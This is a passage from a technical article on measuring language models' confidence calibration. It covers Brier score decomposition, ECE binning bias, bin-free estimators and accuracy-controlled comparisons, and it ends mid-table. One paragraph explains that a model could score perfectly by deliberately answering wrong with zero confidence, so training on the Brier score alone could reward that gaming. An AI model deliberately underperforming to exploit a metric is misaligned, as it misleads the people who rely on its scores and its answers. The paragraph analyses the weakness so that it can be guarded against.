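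These three scores also show what the terms mean in practice. Siegert points out in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that reliability is how much recalibration would improve the score (0.2260 − 0.2115), and resolution is how much the recalibrated confidences improve on the constant (0.2211 − 0.2115). Uncertainty is the constant's score.

A forecaster can rank cases perfectly by probability and still have a worse Brier score than a constant forecast. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) gives an example in which an event's probability is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 or 0.55. The forecaster reports the exact probability in the first five cases but reports 1 instead of 0.55 in the sixth. This exaggeration raises reliability to 0.034, above the resolution of 0.029, so a constant forecast of 0.30 has the better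 Brier score.

Resolution is related to discrimination, but unlike AUROC, it ignores direction. A model that gave 0.1 to every correct answer and 0.9 to every wrong one would have the highest possible resolution but an AUROC of 0. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition to all proper scoring rules, so switching to a different one would still mix calibration and resolution.

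### Comparing confidences for the same answers

When several methods assign confidences to the same answers, the uncertainty term of the Brier score is the same for all of them, but the method with the lower Brier score can still be worse calibrated. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) compared methods on 10,705 answers from the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a small open model. Nearly all the questions were about information in a given passage.

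One method was token confidence. In another, the judge, the same language model rated its answer in a separate call. Laya is a separate model built to output probabilities for decisions. The score head is a small classifier that Alves and Vermeersch trained to predict from the language model's internal state whether an answer is correct. The last column gives the Brier score after Platt scaling.

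| Method | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.134 | 0.10 |
| Judge | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Score head | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Constant at overall accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | – |

Token confidence has a better Brier score than the judge but is worse calibrated, as measured by both ECE and reliability. Its Brier score is better because its higher resolution outweighs its worse reliability. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) recommends the Brier score only for relative assessments of calibration, but this comparison shows that even a relative assessment can be wrong.

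The score head had the highest resolution, but it was strongly underconfident, partly because its training gave correct answers less weight. Its original Brier score therefore only tied with the constant's, and rescaling gave it the best Brier score of all. It was also the most useful method in practice. Alves and Vermeersch calculated what share of answers could be accepted without human review under each method if 95% of the accepted answers had to be correct. The share was 62.1% for the score head, 15.4% for token confidence, 0.5% for the judge and 0.2% for Laya. The score head had the advantage of training on labeled answers from the same datasets. On six other datasets its share was 20.7%, while no other method exceeded 0.4%.

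Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, found a similar contrast in a simulation. The true probabilities of an event were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and perfect predictions were altered in two ways. The first version added 0.1 to every prediction, and the second added or subtracted 0.1 at random. Both had a median Brier score of 0.176, against 0.166 for the perfect predictions. The first version overestimated the event's frequency by 0.095 on average, while the second had no average error. Except near 0 and 1, the random errors leave the predictions calibrated, because the true probability is equally likely to be 0.1 above or below the prediction. The Brier score rose by about the same amount in both versions, mostly because of poor calibration in the first and lost resolution in the second.

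### Forecasting one's own correctness

If two weather forecasters predict rain for the same days, the uncertainty term in their Brier scores is identical and doesn't affect the comparison. Language models can be compared in the same way when they forecast outside events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) had models forecast the outcomes of prediction markets and compared each pair of models only on markets that both had forecast, so that differences in the questions would not affect the result.

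When a model states confidence in its own answers, it is forecasting whether those answers are correct. Two models that take the same test therefore forecast different events, and a difference in accuracy changes the uncertainty term. The uncertainty term is 0.2211 for a model that is right 67% of the time and 0.0475 for one that is right 95% of the time. This is why the first of the two invented models scored so much better despite its worse calibration. It also means that among models with accuracies above 50%, a ranking by Brier score partly reflects general capability. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which compares several kinds of self-assessment, leaves the uncertainty term out of its comparisons because the term depends only on the model's accuracy.

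In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a lower Brier score than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.149 against 0.183) but a higher ECE (0.141 against 0.110). Their accuracies of 74.5% and 70.8% give uncertainty terms of 0.190 and 0.207, so about half of Opus's lead in Brier score comes from its higher accuracy. The rest comes from reliability and resolution combined.

The benchmark's random baseline has a related flaw. Someone who guesses among four options with a confidence of 0.25 has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* reports that five of its 15 models did worse than this. But a perfectly calibrated model that is right 67% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.67 would also do worse, because its uncertainty term is higher than the guesser's. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, had an accuracy of 67.3% and scored 0.191, which is better than the 0.220 it would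 have scored by always giving a confidence of 0.673.

The same problem affects comparisons of one model across tests. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal state, to predict whether Qwen3-14B's answers were correct. Its Brier scores were close, at 0.080 on TriviaQA and 0.089 on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions. But the model answered 72.9% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and only 6.6% of the SimpleQA questions. A constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy on each test would have scored 0.198 on TriviaQA, far worse than the probe, and 0.062 on SimpleQA, better than the probe. The probe's ECE was also much higher on SimpleQA, at 0.089 compared with 0.014 on TriviaQA.

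A model can get a perfect Brier score and an ECE of 0 by deliberately answering every question wrong and giving each answer a confidence of 0. This is possible because the model chooses the answers whose correctness it forecasts. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards honest confidence in a given answer, but it provides no incentive to choose a correct one. Training a model on the Brier score alone could therefore reward deliberate mistakes. RLCR, a training method that Xi and colleagues describe, combines the Brier score with a reward for correctness.

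### Errors in the estimated terms

The three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only when all answers in a group have the same confidence. Researchers often calculate them from wider bins, which creates two further terms. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, derived the full formula:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance

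The within-bin variance measures how much the confidences differ inside each bin. The covariance term is twice the average within-bin covariance between confidence and correctness. It is positive if correct answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones in the same bin.

With ten equal-width bins, all of Model B's answers fall into the top bin, because their confidences are either 0.99 or 0.95. Reliability is then 0.0941, resolution is 0 and uncertainty is 0.2211, for a total of 0.3152. This total differs from the actual Brier score of 0.2979 because it leaves out the within-bin variance, which adds 0.0004, and the within-bin covariance term, which subtracts 0.0177. If 0.99 and 0.95 form separate groups, resolution rises to its maximum of 0.2211 and reliability rises to 0.2979. The binned resolution of 0 would therefore misrepresent the model, whose AUROC of 1 means that its confidences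 perfectly separate correct from incorrect answers.

Stephenson and colleagues found errors of this kind in forecasts of sea surface temperature. When they used few bins, the three-term sum exceeded the actual Brier score by up to 25%. They proposed including the two extra terms in resolution, because a simple recalibration can't easily remove them. Siegert's method of subtracting scores includes them in reliability instead. For Model B in a single bin, the first choice gives a reliability of 0.0941 and a resolution of 0.0173, and the second gives 0.0768 and 0. Both give the correct Brier score, so published values of reliability and resolution are comparable only if the papers use the same bins and treat the extra terms the same way.

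Small samples can also make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten independent answers a confidence of 0.8. On average eight are correct, but a particular test may have seven or nine, and either result produces a squared gap of 0.01 between confidence and accuracy. Over many such tests, the average squared gap is 0.8 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.016, which is larger than Model A's reliability term. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, showed that the usual estimates overstate the reliability term, understate uncertainty, and can either overstate or understate resolution. They also proved that no completely unbiased decomposition exists, and proposed a correction that reduces the bias.

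The correction subtracts accₖ(1 − accₖ) / (nₖ − 1) from each group's squared gap. For Model A, this lowers reliability from 0.0145 to 0.0101. Resolution falls from 0.0096 to 0.0074 and uncertainty rises from 0.2211 to 0.2233, so the total is still 0.2260. Corrected terms can be negative, which is impossible for the quantities they estimate. The constant confidence of 0.67 on the same answers would have a corrected reliability of −0.0022.

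Random variation can matter more than this bias. Siegert (2013) simulated 100 tests of 250 forecasts each, using the forecaster who exaggerated 0.55 to 1. The usual estimate of reliability was too high by 0.003 on average, and the corrected estimate was too low by 0.001. But both estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.012 across tests, roughly a third of the true value of 0.034.

### Two scales and the Brier skill score

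Brier's original score sums the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so when there are two outcomes, such as correct and wrong, it is twice the usual score. Model A's 0.226 would be 0.452 under the original definition.

With more than two outcomes, there is no fixed conversion between the usual and original Brier scores. If a model gives the correct option of a four-option question a probability of 0.6, the usual score is 0.16 however the model divides the remaining 0.4. The original score is 0.32 if all of it goes to one wrong option, but 0.21 if the three wrong options share it equally. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls* uses the original form. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* uses it too, but divides the score by the number of outcomes, so the worst possible score for a four-option question is 0.5 instead of 2. A Brier score is therefore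 hard to interpret without its formula.

The Brier skill score compares a Brier score with that of a simple reference forecast:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier / Brier of the reference

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 matches the reference, and a negative value is worse than the reference. With two outcomes, the factor of two cancels as long as both scores use the same scale. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, so the skill is 1 − 0.19 / 0.42 = 0.55.

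For a language model, the usual reference is a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy. The reference score then equals the uncertainty term, so the skill score becomes (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty. The table applies this formula to some of the published *ConfidenceBench* results.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Brier score | Uncertainty | Skill | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 | 0.069 |
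| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 | 0.053 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.745 | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.22 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.708 | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.11 | 0.110 |

The first three have almost the same Brier score but very different skill. Gemini's score comes more from its high accuracy, while the human tester's confidences improved more on the constant. The human result comes from one volunteer who answered 200 questions with internet access and a minute for each, so the small lead over Claude Opus 4.6 may be due to chance.

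The skill score still does not isolate calibration. Claude Opus 4.5 has twice the skill of Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though its ECE is higher. Skill can also be low when no forecaster could do much better. In one of Hoessly's simulations, the true probabilities clustered around 0.5, and even perfect predictions had a Brier score only 0.022 below that of a constant prediction, which is a skill of about 0.09.

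The skill score also depends on the reference forecast. Suppose the model from the chemistry and law example gives confidences equal to its accuracies in the two subjects, 0.96 and 0.64. Its Brier score is 0.134, against 0.160 for a constant 0.80, so its skill is 0.16. But its confidence is the same for every question within a subject, so it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones there. If the reference is each subject's accuracy, the skill is 0. Siegert recommends a reference that uses readily available patterns, such as this difference between subjects, because a weaker one exaggerates the value of the forecasts.

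The skill score is not strictly proper when its reference comes from the same answers as the Brier score, because the outcomes then affect both parts of the ratio. Murphy showed that this problem disappears as the sample grows. The skill score is also undefined for a model whose answers are all correct or all wrong, since the uncertainty term is then 0.

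## How much of a reported calibration error comes from binning and sample size?

A perfectly calibrated model almost never has an ECE of 0 on a real test, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance and ECE averages the absolute gaps, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) prefer to read the "E" in ECE as "estimated". They distinguish this estimate from the true calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over unlimited answers.

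Suppose a calibrated model gives 200 answers confidences close to 0.7, and a researcher sorts them into ten bins of 20. On average 14 answers in a bin are correct, but the accuracy of a bin has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.10. The average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the expected gap in each bin is about 0.08, and so is the expected ECE. With 2,000 answers in ten bins of 200, the expected ECE falls to about 0.026. In general, for a calibrated model with m answers in each bin and confidence near p:

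expected ECE ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / m)

Using more bins raises the expected ECE, because each bin then holds fewer answers. The same 200 answers have an expected ECE of 0.026 in a single bin and 0.11 in 20 bins. If every answer has its own bin, a correct answer has a gap of 0.3 and a wrong one a gap of 0.7, so the expected ECE is 0.42.

Chance adds much less to a large calibration error than to a small one. The table shows average results for models with confidence near 0.7 that are overconfident by the same amount in all ten bins.

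| True overconfidence | ECE, 200 answers | ECE, 2,000 answers | RMS error, 200 answers | RMS error, 2,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

When a model is overconfident by 0.30, nearly every bin shows overconfidence despite chance variation, so the chance variations cancel across bins in the ECE. They never cancel completely in the RMS error, because squaring makes every deviation positive. With 200 answers, a perfectly calibrated model and one that is overconfident by 0.05 have almost the same expected ECE.

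This bias also makes results by subject harder to interpret, although they can reveal hidden miscalibration. If 2,000 answers are split equally among ten subjects, a perfectly calibrated model with confidence near 0.7 has an expected ECE of 0.026 on the whole test but 0.08 in each subject, just because each subject has fewer answers.

### Simulations with a known calibration error

Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias by simulation, since the true calibration error of a real model is unknown. For each of ten image classifiers, covering four network designs and three datasets, they fitted one curve to the distribution of its confidences and another to its accuracy at each confidence. These two curves determine the true error exactly. The researchers then drew 1,000 artificial test sets from the curves, calculated the calibration error of each with 15 bins, and compared the average with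 the true error. They used squared gaps, so their results concern the RMS error.

The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. In further simulations, a calibrated model's measured error could still be off by 2 percentage points with 5,000 answers. With 200 answers, a measured error of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed.

A formula in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives almost the same 2%. If a calibrated model's confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected squared error with K equal-width bins and n answers is about K / (6n), where 1/6 is the average of c(1 − c), the variance of a single outcome at confidence c. For 15 bins and 5,000 answers, this gives 0.0005, whose square root is 0.022.

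Roelofs and colleagues also asked how many answers a test needs to detect miscalibration if it may wrongly flag a calibrated model only 5% of the time. Detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500, the test reliably detected only true errors above 10%.

The bias can also lead to the wrong choice of recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on each of the ten classifiers. For only three classifiers was the same method ranked first by both the standard estimate of calibration error and their best estimate of the true error.

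### Wide bins can hide miscalibration

Using fewer bins reduces the effect of chance, but real errors in opposite directions can cancel out within a wide bin. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.91 and are all correct, while the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and are 90% correct. Each group's confidence is off by 0.09. With ten equal-width bins, all the answers fall into the top bin, where the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is 0. With 20 bins, the two groups separate and the ECE is 0.09.

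*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proved that, with unlimited data, binned calibration error can understate the true error but never exceed it. Chatterjee and Barber construct an extreme case in which a model's accuracy alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below its confidence, completing 25 cycles across the confidence range. The true RMS error is 0.20, but ten bins give at most 0.13, wherever their boundaries lie.

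The two errors have opposite signs, so a measured ECE is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true error. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive a limit on the total error for B equal-width bins and n answers:

average error of the ECE ≤ (1 + L) / B + √(2B × ln 2 / n)

The first term comes from the width of the bins and falls as B increases, while the second comes from chance and rises. L is a limit on how steeply accuracy can change with confidence. With L = 1, answers whose confidences differ by 0.1 can differ in accuracy by at most 0.1.

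The limit is lowest when the number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of answers, so a test with eight times as many answers should have twice as many bins. Even then, the limit only halves. The limit is also very conservative, since for 2,500 answers and L = 1 it is still about 0.20 with the best choice of about 31 bins. The formula is more useful for deciding how the number of bins should grow than for estimating the error of a particular ECE.

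### Equal widths or equal counts

Equal-width bins work badly when most confidences are close together. If 90% of a model's answers have confidence above 0.9, one of ten equal-width bins holds all of those answers and the other nine share the remaining 10%. The full bin may hide miscalibration, and chance dominates the results in the sparse ones. Equal-count bins, which each hold the same number of answers, avoid both problems where the answers are concentrated. In Roelofs and colleagues' simulations, equal-count bins consistently had a smaller bias than equal-width bins.

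Bins that hold equal numbers of answers can be very wide where answers are rare. One bin might have to cover confidences from 0.2 to 0.7 to collect enough answers. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* suggests a compromise in which bins are as close to equal width as possible while each still has enough answers.

The ranking of models or methods can depend on how calibration error is computed. According to Roelofs and colleagues, Jeremy Nixon and others found in 2019 that expected calibration error (ECE) is sensitive to the number of bins, how they are formed, and whether the gaps are squared. In that work, the ranking of recalibration methods was more consistent with equal-count bins.

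When the number of answers per bin is fixed, a larger test does not reduce the effect of chance, as it does when the number of bins is fixed. Chatterjee and Barber showed this with four sentiment classifiers on samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews, using all 50,000 of their reviews to estimate the true squared error. With an average of 20 reviews per bin, the binned error remained too high even in the largest samples. A fixed ten bins worked well for two of the classifiers but gave inconsistent results for the other two.

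Equal-count bins cause another problem for stated confidence, because language models often state the same few values. If 100 answers all have a confidence of 0.80, sorting by confidence does not determine which answers go into which bin. Suppose these are the 50 chemistry and 50 law answers from the earlier example, the file lists the chemistry answers first, and the researcher uses two bins of 50. Each subject then fills one bin, and the ECE is 0.16. If the researcher shuffles the file before sorting, both bins contain a mix of subjects, and the ECE averages about 0.03. If all 100 answers go into one bin, the ECE is 0.

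The simplest remedy is to group all answers that have the same stated confidence. The result then doesn't depend on the order of answers in the file, and no group mixes different confidences. Rarely used confidence values still produce small groups with large chance errors, so the researcher may have to merge those groups with their neighbors.

### The scoring of Humanity's Last Exam

HLE's calibration errors are also calculated using bins that follow the distribution of the confidences. On the leaderboard, Phan and colleagues say they use the default settings of code from *PixMix*, a 2022 paper by Dan Hendrycks and others (preprint 2021). *PixMix* describes its method as "adaptive binning". *AugMix*, an earlier paper with the same lead author, put 100 predictions in each bin. If the HLE code has the same default, 2,500 answers make 25 bins.

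The bin size matters more on smaller tests. *TCSAlgBench* applied the HLE code to 398 proofs with a bin size of 40, which makes about ten bins. If a calibrated model's confidence were near 0.5 on every proof, chance alone would produce an RMS error of about √(0.25 / 40) = 0.08.

Some of the HLE figures from Scale AI are lower than the standard formula allows. The random baseline of Han and colleagues spreads confidences evenly from 0 to 100%, so for a model with accuracy a, its RMS error should be:

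√(1/12 + (0.5 − a)²)

Here 1/12 is the variance of the random confidences, and 0.5 is their mean. The table compares this formula's values with the published baselines, in percent. Its last two columns compare each model's published error with the difference between its mean confidence and its accuracy.

| Model | Random baseline, calculated | Random baseline, published | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Model's error, published |
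|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41 | 36 | 35 | 34 |
| o4-mini | 43 | 39 | 59 | 57 |
| o3-mini | 47 | 42 | 83 | 80 |
| o1 | 51 | 45 | 85 | 83 |

All four published baselines are 4 to 6 points too low. The models' own reported errors are also too low, because they are smaller than the overall difference between confidence and accuracy, and an RMS error that counts every answer can't be. Rounding could explain this for o3 but not for the other three models. If the means and the errors come from the same answers, the calculation must have left some answers out or given them too little weight.

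A likely explanation, inferred from the published numbers, is that the code omits the bin with the highest confidences but still divides by the total number of answers. The most confident answers contribute most to the random baseline because their confidence is furthest from the models' low accuracy. Leaving out the least confident answers instead would barely change the baseline.

The size of the omitted bin is less certain. Leaving out 100 of 2,500 answers would lower the baselines only to about 39% for o3 and 48% for o1. To match the published 36% and 45%, nearly 200 answers (7% to 8%) would have to be left out. The last bin could be that large if it also included the answers left over after the others were filled, but this is also a guess.

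If the explanation is right, the omission changes the errors by a few percentage points, which is small compared with the difference between o3's 34% and o1's 83%. It would matter more when comparing a published HLE error with one calculated using different code. The comparison between o3 and its random baseline is probably still sound, because o3's confidences were also spread almost evenly and the omission would lower both figures.

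### Correcting for chance

Ferro and Fricker's correction to the Brier score's reliability term also reduces the bias of a squared calibration error, but it does not apply to ordinary ECE. It needs at least two answers in each bin and assumes that the outcomes are independent. It does not recover miscalibration that averages out within a wide bin.

Roelofs and colleagues propose a method that chooses the number of equal-count bins automatically. It starts with two bins and adds more until the accuracy of some bin falls below that of the bin before it. On the simulated image classifiers, the method's estimates were slightly more accurate overall than the debiased estimates, though the debiased estimates were better for perfectly calibrated models. The automatic method's estimates led to the right recalibration method for seven of the ten classifiers instead of three.

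The method assumes that true accuracy never falls as confidence rises, so any fall in the data must be due to chance. Roelofs and colleagues justify this assumption for classifiers trained to maximize the likelihood of the correct label. o3's results on HLE suggest that it may not hold for the confidence that a language model writes out.

### Estimators without bins

Smooth ECE, developed by Jarosław Błasiok and Preetum Nakkiran, replaces bins with weighted averages over nearby confidences and chooses the width of the averaging automatically. The score therefore doesn't jump when an answer's confidence crosses a bin boundary. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains that smooth ECE is consistent with a different measure, the distance from the model's confidences to the nearest perfectly calibrated ones. Smooth ECE and binned ECE can therefore differ even on a very large test.

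Berta and colleagues' estimator, V-ECE, separates the answers used to find miscalibration from those used to measure it. It divides the answers into five parts, fits a recalibration model on four, and uses that model on the fifth only to decide whether each confidence is too high or too low. An answer contributes its confidence minus its outcome if the confidence is too high, and its outcome minus its confidence if it is too low. V-ECE repeats this until each part has been held out once, then averages the contributions to estimate the calibration error.

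For Model A, the recalibration model should adjust both confidence levels, 0.9 and 0.6, downward. The estimate is then 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.11, the same as the ECE. If the recalibration model wrongly adjusted 0.6 upward, the second term would become negative and the estimate would fall to 0.07. Adjustments in the wrong direction can only lower the expected estimate, so V-ECE tends to understate the true error. It avoids the usual upward bias because chance patterns in the first four parts don't recur in the fifth.

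Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on the predictions of 176 classifiers for tabular data. They fitted another model to each classifier's real outcomes, then drew artificial outcomes from that model's probabilities, so they knew the true calibration error. When the error was measured using absolute gaps, most estimators that fitted and measured miscalibration on the same data overestimated it in 69% to 98% of the tests, while the versions of V-ECE overestimated it in 13% to 34%.

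V-ECE's typical estimate was 84% of the true error for absolute gaps but only 37% for squared gaps, because the absolute version needs only the direction of each error, while the squared version also needs its size. Ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was about as accurate as V-ECE for absolute gaps, and estimators that reused the same answers were better at ranking the eight models tested on each dataset. Most of these classifiers were well calibrated, with a median true error of 0.012, so the results are weak evidence about models with errors as large as those on HLE.

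Chatterjee and Barber's rank-based estimator sorts the answers by confidence and multiplies the error of each answer by that of the next:

rank-based estimate = (1 / n) × Σᵢ (yᵢ − cᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ₊₁)

Here yᵢ and cᵢ are the outcome and the confidence, as in the Brier score. If a model is calibrated, neighboring errors are independent and average zero, so their products also average zero. If a model is overconfident by 0.15 at some confidence level, the products there average 0.15² = 0.0225. The sum therefore estimates the squared calibration error without using bins. Its expected value never exceeds the true squared error, and is far below it only if accuracy changes erratically between neighboring confidences.

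On the sentiment classifiers, this estimator was much closer to the true error than the binned ones. Its basic form assumes that no two answers have the same confidence, which suits token confidence better than stated confidence because token confidence rarely repeats exactly. Chatterjee and Barber extend the estimator to handle ties.

No estimator of calibration error is accurate in every case. Suppose each answer has a different confidence near 0.5 and about half the answers are correct. Each answer might have had a 0.5 probability of being correct, which is perfect calibration. Or the exact confidence might determine the outcome, so that any answer at 0.5013 would be right and any answer at 0.5014 would be wrong. The data would look the same in both cases, but the squared calibration error would be 0 in the first and about 0.25 in the second. Any estimator must therefore be wrong by at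 least 0.125 in one of them, however many answers there are. Chatterjee and Barber state a general version of this result. Every method therefore has to assume some regularity in how accuracy changes with confidence.

### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval shows how much a calibration error might vary between tests. Researchers often calculate one with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws answers from the test with replacement and recalculates the error. But *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) found that bootstrap intervals contain the true value less often than they should, especially when the calibration error is small.

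The problem arises partly because bootstrap resampling adds chance variation to what is already in the data. In the example of the calibrated model with 200 answers, the ECE averages 0.08 on the original tests but about 0.11 on the resampled ones, which is further from the true value of 0.

Sun and colleagues derive an interval from a debiased estimate of the squared error. As the test grows, the estimate's random variation shrinks faster for a calibrated model than for a miscalibrated one, so they treat the two cases separately. The interval includes 0 only if the estimate is small enough to be consistent with perfect calibration. If it does include 0, a developer could claim that the test did not distinguish the model from a calibrated one, which is weaker than showing that the model is calibrated.

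The interval relies on a large sample, a smooth relationship between confidence and accuracy, and confidences that cover the whole possible range. A model whose confidences are always 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95 does not meet the last condition.

For such a model, a researcher can simulate perfect calibration by keeping every stated confidence, marking each answer correct at random with that probability, and recalculating the ECE, repeating this many times. For Model A, with 60 answers at 0.9 and 40 at 0.6, the simulated ECE averages 0.043. It reaches Model A's actual ECE of 0.11 or more in only about 1.3% of the simulated tests. Model A's overconfidence is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although its true calibration error could easily be somewhat larger or smaller than 0.11.

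### When the choice of bins matters

Binning has little effect on comparisons between large calibration errors on large tests. In late 2026, the errors on the HLE leaderboard ranged from 20% to 89%. With 100 answers per bin, chance adds at most 0.05² = 0.0025 to the squared error. Subtracting this would lower the smallest published error from 20% to 19.4%, and o3's from 34% to 33.6%. If a bin was omitted, that would matter more than chance, but neither could account for a difference of 20 or 30 points.

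The choice of binning matters much more when errors are small, tests are short or models are close together. With 200 answers in ten equal-count bins, the ECE of a calibrated model with confidence near 0.7 has a standard deviation of about 0.02 from test to test, so two such models would often differ by 0.02 or more by chance. In *ConfidenceBench*, the human tester's ECE was 0.053 and Claude Opus 4.6's was 0.069. That difference is too small to show which was better calibrated, and the human tester's entire error could be due to chance.

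## Can calibration scores be compared between models of different accuracy?

A more accurate model can have a better calibration score without being any better at judging its own answers. Suppose two models give every answer a confidence of 0.9, and one is right 50% of the time and the other 80%. Their ECEs are 0.4 and 0.1. Their Brier scores are 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41 and 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17. The second model does much better on both metrics, although both models give the same confidence to every answer.

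*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* derives how strong this effect is. Let a be a model's accuracy, μ₁ its mean confidence on correct answers and μ₀ its mean confidence on wrong ones. If the model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy, which works out to:

ECE = μ₀ − a × (1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

If two such models have the same μ₁ and μ₀, each additional percentage point of accuracy lowers the ECE by 1 − (μ₁ − μ₀) points. If confidence is constant, the drop is a full point. If mean confidence is 0.95 on correct answers and 0.55 on wrong ones, the drop is 0.6 points. Accuracy therefore distorts the comparison most when confidence carries little information about which answers are right.

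When models are underconfident, higher accuracy can increase expected calibration error (ECE). If two models always give a confidence of 0.6 and are right 70% and 90% of the time, their ECEs are 0.1 and 0.3, respectively. The more accurate model can also have a better Brier score even when both models are perfectly calibrated, because the score includes an uncertainty term that depends on accuracy.

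*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* compared eight pairs of models on five datasets to see whether the effect matters in practice. Across the 40 comparisons, the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE had a correlation of −0.670 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.45). The larger a model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other model's. This doesn't prove that accuracy caused the lower ECE, since more capable models might also produce better confidences. The paper therefore repeated the comparisons in three ways that control for accuracy.

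### Three accuracy-controlled comparisons

The *distribution-aligned* comparison reweights the more accurate model's answers so that its weighted accuracy equals the other model's. If the more accurate model has accuracy a_A and the other has a_B, each correct answer gets the weight a_B / a_A and each wrong one gets (1 − a_B) / (1 − a_A). In the example, these weights are 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Out of 100 answers, the 80 correct ones then count as 50, and so do the 20 wrong ones. The more accurate model's ECE rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the same as the other model's.

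The *instance-aligned* comparison uses only the questions that both models answered correctly or both answered wrongly, so the two models have the same accuracy on them. Across the 40 combinations of model pair and dataset, a median of 78% of the questions remained, and the lowest share was 55%. This method can also show which model was more confident on the questions that both got wrong.

The *candidate-aligned* comparison puts both models' answers to each question into a shared pool. Each model then rates every answer in the pool, and the calibration error compares these ratings with whether each answer is correct. This comparison can reveal whether a model rates its own answers higher than equally good answers from the other model.

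The paper recommends the distribution-aligned comparison as the default and the instance-aligned one as a check. It treats the candidate-aligned comparison as a diagnostic, because judging a pool of answers is a different task for a model from stating confidence in its own answers.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Earlier studies reported that larger models are often better calibrated than smaller ones, and that models that reason before answering are often better calibrated on reasoning tasks. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* tested both claims on open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS families. Three of its eight model pairs differed in size. The other five compared the same model with and without reasoning, or with high and low reasoning effort.

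Two of the datasets, FreshQA and TriviaQA, consist of factual questions. The other three are GPQA Diamond (expert-level science), the reasoning part of LiveBench, and the computer science, chemistry and physics questions of MMLU-Pro. The paper measured confidence as stated confidence, P(True) and sampled agreement over ten runs. It used two metrics and three controlled comparisons, for a total of 720 tests of whether the raw ranking held.

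In 265 of the 720 tests (37%), the model with the better raw score had the worse controlled score. Some of these reversals involved small differences that could be due to chance, but 122 persisted in at least 95% of 2,000 resamples of the questions. Reversals were much more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than 10 percentage points, but their frequency did not keep rising with larger differences.

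The results varied widely between pairs. The table shows four pairs, with accuracy and ECE in percent. The last three columns show how much lower the second model's ECE was than the first's, so a negative number means the second model's ECE was higher.

| Models and dataset | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Raw advantage | Distribution-aligned | Instance-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, MMLU-Pro, stated confidence | 49.0, 71.6 | 44.8, 23.0 | 21.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
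| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, MMLU-Pro, stated confidence | 31.6, 57.6 | 57.3, 28.5 | 28.8 | 17.4 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-8B without and with reasoning, MMLU-Pro, stated confidence | 70.9, 85.6 | 25.1, 12.6 | 12.5 | −0.9 | −1.3 |
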